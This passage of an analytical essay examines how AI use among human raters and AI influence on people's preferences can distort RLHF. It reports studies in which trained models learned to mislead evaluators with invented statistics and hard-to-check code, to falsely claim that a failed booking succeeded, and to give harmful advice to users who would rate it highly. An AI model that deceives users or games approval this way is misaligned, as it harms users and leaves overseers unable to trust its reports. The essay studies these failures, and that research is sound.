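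### A legal duty to guard against automation bias

The EU's AI Act will soon require some of this for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and education. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and remain aware of automation bias.

The duty does not apply yet. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the package of changes to the Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026 mostly bought time. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the changes postponed the deadline for high-risk systems in the Act's eight listed areas by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the oversight duties unchanged. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last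 updated October 2026), also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

Awareness is a weak safeguard if it comes only from a warning on the screen. Jain's raters read several times that the fact-checker could be wrong or misleading, but its verdicts still led them into errors. Before the deadline, providers could plant errors and measure how many their overseers catch with and without the system's output in front of them.

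## What the evidence means for learning human preferences

Preference learning means training an AI on people's choices between outputs. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If a reviewer approves a wrong answer, training a model on that approval may teach it to repeat the mistake. And if an AI's answer has crowded out the thinking behind people's choices, the developer may mistake what an AI suggested for what people value.

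### From choices to rewards

In standard RLHF, people see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then adjusts the assistant so that its responses score higher. The link between choices and scores usually comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of choosing response A over response B a logistic function of the difference in their rewards, r_A and r_B:

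P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the rewards are equal, people choose A half the time. A one-point advantage raises that to 73%, and a two-point advantage to 88%. Developers use the formula in reverse. If a share p of people choose A, the learned reward gap is

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

The formula treats a choice made after an hour's thought exactly like one made in five seconds. To interpret the rewards as a measure of what people value, the developer has to make three assumptions:

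- Choices reflect values: people choose the response they value more, apart from random slips.
- People can reflect: they have the time, knowledge and ability to work out which response that is.
- The AI does not shape the choice: neither the model in training nor any other AI has steered the person towards an answer.

### What people would prefer on reflection

The second assumption matters because many researchers want AI to learn considered judgments rather than first reactions. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, define human values as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". They expect direct questions to get mostly fast, intuitive answers, and they want training to draw on slower deliberation as well. They suggest, among other things, asking people which option they prefer in light of a particular argument.

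Irving and Askell's ideal is the answer a person would give after overcoming their biases, with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell warn that it may not be well defined for real people, because there may be no perfectly rational self underneath the biases. They also expect people to keep disagreeing however long they reflect.

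Two other proposals rely on considered judgment. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord are associated with the long reflection, a period in which humanity, once safe from extinction, would work out its values before doing anything irreversible.

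Crowding out would threaten the long reflection, in which people do the thinking themselves, because they would do it badly if they had lost the habit. It would also threaten coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI predicts where people's thinking would lead, because people who copy the AI's answers give it little evidence for that prediction.

No experiment so far shows that people are losing the ability to reflect on their values. The studies that took the AI away tested skills such as fractions, programming and essay writing, after weeks of use at most. The claim that AI will make the second assumption false is therefore only an inference.

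### When many raters adopt the same verdict

Suppose 70% of people would prefer response A on reflection. Before choosing, a share s of raters ask an AI, which recommends B, and follow its recommendation. The rest choose as they would on reflection. Raters then choose A in 0.7 × (1 − s) of cases.

| Share who adopt the AI's verdict | Share who choose A | Learned reward gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
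| 0% | 70% | +0.85 |
| 20% | 56% | +0.24 |
| 29% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 42% | −0.32 |

Once s passes about 0.29, the gap changes sign, and the developer trains the assistant to give the response that most people would reject on reflection.

Hiring more raters does not help, because the new ones adopt the same wrong verdict. With 100 raters and s at 0.4, there is about a 4% chance that most of them will choose A. With 10,000 raters that chance is almost zero, so the developer becomes more certain of the wrong conclusion.

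Independent errors would do much less damage. If the same 40% of raters flipped a coin instead of asking an AI, raters overall would still choose A 62% of the time, giving a reward gap of +0.49. That gap would be too small, but it would still correctly favor A.

The AI can also distort the reward when it sides with the majority. If it favoured A, 82% of raters would choose A, and the gap would be +1.52 instead of +0.85. The developer would think people agree more than they do, and the minority's view would count for less.

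This example covers a single comparison. Across a whole dataset, the damage depends on how often the AI's verdict differs from the majority's considered view. That frequency is hard to measure because it requires knowing what people would prefer on reflection.

### Do raters hand their work to AI?

Many paid online workers use AI for writing tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise texts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the share at around 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, reduced use by about half.

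More recent evidence suggests that the practice has continued. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, including 100 who had collected written answers from online workers. Forty-four of them had seen answers they believed an AI had written, and six of those had kept such answers in their data and treated them like any others. Researchers with more than five years of experience were more likely to report such answers (60%), which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed them. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, said they used AI for open-ended questions.

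All of these figures are for written text, and the rate of AI use could be quite different when people choose between two responses. A worker who wants to save effort can click at random, which is quicker than pasting both responses into a chatbot. Random clicks only shrink the reward gap. But a worker paid for accuracy, or faced with two long technical answers, has more reason to ask an AI. This would also be harder to detect, because researchers in the survey relied mostly on writing style, which clicks don't have, and unusually fast completion.

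Raters may also consult an AI without adopting its verdict. If 34% of raters consulted one but half of them made up their own minds, s would be 0.17 and the reward in the example would keep its sign. Jain and colleagues found that raters defer to an AI's wrong verdict when it comes with reasons, but those raters were checking facts, and the researchers had given them the verdict.

Asking raters whether an AI influenced them may not show whether it did. Guingrich and colleagues point out that a person can depend on an AI for a belief and still feel that they reached it independently.

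### Models that learn to convince raters

The response itself can also mislead raters, even if they never consult an AI. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by training small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asking people to judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

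| What training rewarded | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: predicted judgments of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers: predicted preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely made the models more correct, but it led people to approve of their outputs more often and catch fewer of their mistakes, which is direct evidence against the third assumption.

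It is not evidence of crowding out, however. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Both groups tried at least as hard and still did worse, because the mistakes were harder to find. The trained models invented more convincing statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

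The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, which naturally leads it to write code that survives simple checks. The question-answering results are stronger evidence, because there the reward came from models trained on people's actual judgments. In the first of those experiments, the people who supplied those judgments had no time limit, so more time may not be enough to prevent the problem.

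When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead of approval, the models became more correct and misled people far less often. Correctness is a safer reward than approval when a developer can check it independently, for example by running a full set of tests on a program. But no such check exists for whether a reply to a grieving friend is kind. The models were also much weaker than current ones, so we can't tell from this experiment how large the effect is today.

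### Training on users' approval

Developers can also train on users' ratings, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, which are free to collect. Unlike paid raters, users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and a model can learn to adjust how it treats each person accordingly.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and gave bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage those who would rate encouragement highly.

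The model learned this even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, and it gave normal advice to almost everyone else. In the example with responses A and B, 29% of raters had to adopt the wrong verdict before the reward changed sign, because one score applied to everybody. A model that can recognise the users who will reward bad advice has no such threshold, since it can please them without displeasing the rest.

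Attempts to prevent this only partly worked. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could make a developer overconfident about its safety.

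All of these users were language models told how to react, so the results show what training can do if some people give such ratings, but they don't measure how many people do. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic because users who took up a harmful habit always enjoyed it. But the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and the ratings from Claude's users showed that real people do reward flattery.

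### Preferences that an AI can change

So far, people's considered preferences have stayed fixed while their choices went wrong. An AI might also change the preferences themselves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that the goal of satisfying someone's preferences then becomes ambiguous. In their model, the AI tries to maximise

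U = Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is what the AI does, and R_θ is the value a person places on the result when in the state of mind θ. The AI's actions can change θ, so somebody has to decide which state of mind should do the judging.

Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If his AI shows them to him anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. His original self rates each showing at −100, and his converted self rates it at +100. If Bob's current opinion counts at each step, converting him scores −100 once and then +100 at every later step, so the total is positive from the third step onwards.

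| Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob at the start | If he starts out as a believer, the AI keeps him one, even if he later has doubts |
| Bob at each moment | Converting him pays off from the third step |
| Bob at the end | Converting him pays off immediately |
| An idealised Bob | Someone has to decide what the idealised Bob wants |
| Every possible Bob | The AI may do only what all of them prefer to inaction, which here means doing nothing |

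Carroll and colleagues examine eight objectives, including these five, and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. They place coherent extrapolated volition in the fourth row. They suggest that standard RLHF resembles the objective in the third row, because people judge a response after reading it, by which time it may have swayed them. The comparison fits better when users rate their own conversations than when paid raters read two replies to someone else's question.

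We can't tell from the mathematics which influence is legitimate. Suppose a teacher persuades a reluctant pupil to read poetry, and the pupil comes to love it. The numbers could be the same as Bob's, but most people would approve of the teacher's influence. To tell the cases apart, we need information about how the change came about that a record of choices doesn't contain, such as whether the person heard good reasons and could have rejected them.

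### Which links have evidence

The argument that crowding out will distort what AI learns about people has several steps, and researchers have tested some much better than others.

| Link | Closest evidence | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paid workers use AI | Estimates of 30% to 46% on summarising tasks | The rate when workers choose between responses |
| Raters adopt an AI's wrong verdict | Fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues | The same test on questions of value |
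| Training on approval makes mistakes more convincing | Wen and colleagues, with real raters | A test with current models |
| Training on user ratings teaches a model to target vulnerable people | Williams and colleagues, with simulated users | Evidence from real users |
| Less deliberation leads to the wrong reward | The arithmetic for responses A and B | A reward model trained on choices made with and without an AI's verdict |
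| An AI changes people's values and then learns the changed values | The formal model by Carroll and colleagues; short-term persuasion experiments | Measurements of people's values over years |

The fifth link connects crowding out to preference learning, and an experiment could test it fairly cheaply. One group would compare responses alone, and another would compare them with an AI's verdict on the screen. A third group would spend a day on fewer comparisons, discussing them with other people and using no AI. Researchers would then train one reward model on the first group's choices and another on the second's, and see which better predicted the third group's choices. If both models did equally well, crowding out would matter much less for preference learning than the example suggests.

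### Feedback after the outcome

Developers could ask for ratings after users see how the advice turned out. The tenant might give the assistant a high rating when it tells her what she hopes to hear about her deposit, and a low one after the landlord shows that the advice was wrong. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this hindsight feedback. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people, so they had an AI simulate what the user would do and what would happen next. An AI judge then rated the conversation in light of that outcome.

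They tested the resulting assistants on 200 people in an imaginary online shop. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which products met it. Everyone rated the assistant twice, and between the two ratings those who had bought something learned whether it was suitable. A purchase scored −1 if the product was unsuitable and up to 1 if it was suitable and cheap, and buying nothing scored zero.

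| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate approval is a poor guide. People were equally happy with both assistants, although one led to much worse purchases. In an example from the same shop, a model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

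The experiment covered only ten shopping scenarios, each with a clear right answer that people learned within minutes. Many questions, including most moral ones, never get such an answer. Ratings given in hindsight are also unreliable if the AI has changed what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant finds that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with her unhealthy diet, so she would rate the assistant highly even in hindsight.

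### Raters who deliberate

Another option is to improve the judgments that go into training. If safeguards like those in the summarising task cut s from 40% to 20% in the example with responses A and B, the learned gap would regain the right sign but would be only +0.24, less than a third of its true size. But in the summarising task, workers who were asked not to use AI left more of the essential information out of their summaries.

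A developer could also estimate the AI's influence and correct for it. Suppose a random sample of raters worked under supervision without AI and 70% chose A, while 42% of the other raters did. The difference would show how much AI use had distorted the choices, and the developer could train on the supervised figure. This would not solve the problem Wen and colleagues found, because the supervised raters would still read the misleading responses.

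Irving and Askell, who favour debate between AIs with a human judge, suggest that debate may amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses, making good judges better but turning a weak judge's biases into worse mistakes. There might then be a minimum level of ability below which debate does harm. They call this only an intuition, but if they are right, crowding out is more dangerous, because a small loss of ability could push some judges below that level. This possibility also gives developers a reason to test and train judges before relying on them.

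The simulations by Chandra and colleagues suggest that more deliberation will help only if raters have another source of information. Given ten more minutes, a rater with access to independent evidence may catch a mistake that a rater who can only reread the AI's argument will miss.

### Written principles

Developers can also rely less on ratings by writing down principles for how a model should behave and having an AI judge its responses against them. A small group can then think for months about what to reward, and outsiders can read the principles and object to them. Crowding out among raters matters less because training depends less on their quick judgments.

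Anthropic uses a document of this kind in training Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, address users' reasoning directly:

- Reliance: Claude should accept the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in programming, but someone who has said they want to improve should get different help.
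- Independent thinking: Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant and favour "independent thinking over reliance on Claude".
- Trust: people may depend on an AI as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that their trust responds to how reliable it is.
- Manipulation: if Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, that is a warning sign.

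The document therefore does not treat all deference as harmful, which fits the evidence that copying a reliable answer is often sensible. Its condition on trust is harder to meet because, as Jones and colleagues found, people adjust their trust in response to an assistant's errors only if they learn the right answers. For people's trust in an AI to be warranted, the AI would have to help them find out when it is wrong.

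The reflection test has a similar weakness. Claude has to predict what a person would endorse after thinking it over, and its own answers may already have shaped that thinking. AI also helped write the principles, whose listed authors include "several Claude models". This doesn't make the principles wrong, but written principles reduce AI's influence on what it learns without removing it.

Training may not achieve a stated goal, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may fall short of the document's ideals. Williams and colleagues gave written principles to the model that filtered their training data. None of the filters they tested, including this one, was clearly best, though they used a small model as the judge. Anthropic could test whether training achieves its own goals by tracking whether regular users of Claude get better at spotting its mistakes over several months.

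### Could AI corrupt the values it is meant to learn?

The computer scientist Wei Dai has warned that AI could corrupt human values even while trying to help. It might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, or change the world so fast that people's moral thinking can't keep up.

In the example with responses A and B, the 40% who adopted the AI's verdict would have formed their own preference if they had thought about it. In Dai's scenario, they have thought about it with the AI's help and now sincerely prefer B. Whether the developer supervised the raters, asked people in hindsight or had them deliberate carefully, it would find that most people want B. The developer would have measured people's values correctly, but the AI would already have changed them.

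There is little evidence that using an AI assistant changes people's basic values. The persuasion experiments changed people's beliefs for weeks or months, but a belief about one conspiracy theory is easier to change than a basic value, and no experiment has tracked people's values over years of using an assistant.

Not every change that AI makes to people's values should be treated as corruption. People have always learned their values from parents, teachers, friends and books, and few would want to undo all of that. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that the values people would develop without AI may not be the best ones, so an AI forbidden to influence anyone could not help people improve them. But parents and teachers disagree with one another, so their mistakes partly cancel out, like those of the raters who flipped coins. By contrast, Guingrich and colleagues point out that most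 chatbot users talk to one of a few models, and that an update could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction.

AI might also make people better at reflecting. Askell and colleagues want Claude to help people be "smarter and saner" by their own standards. The experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that an AI can do this by asking questions, though the questions may need checking for bias.

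Irving and Askell are more cautious. They suggest that when people disagree about values, an AI can choose an action that is reasonable on any view, or wait while people deliberate further. They accept that waiting is sometimes impossible, as when a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve one way or the other, but they believe that a safe delay usually exists for long-term decisions. Delay protects against acting too soon on corrupted values, but people's values can still be corrupted if they spend the delay talking to the same AI.

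Researchers could look for this kind of corruption by having several groups deliberate about the same moral question over months, some with differently trained assistants and some with none. If the groups reached similar conclusions, the assistants probably did not determine the result. If each group with an assistant ended up close to that assistant's starting position, developers would have good reason not to treat those conclusions as the group's own values.
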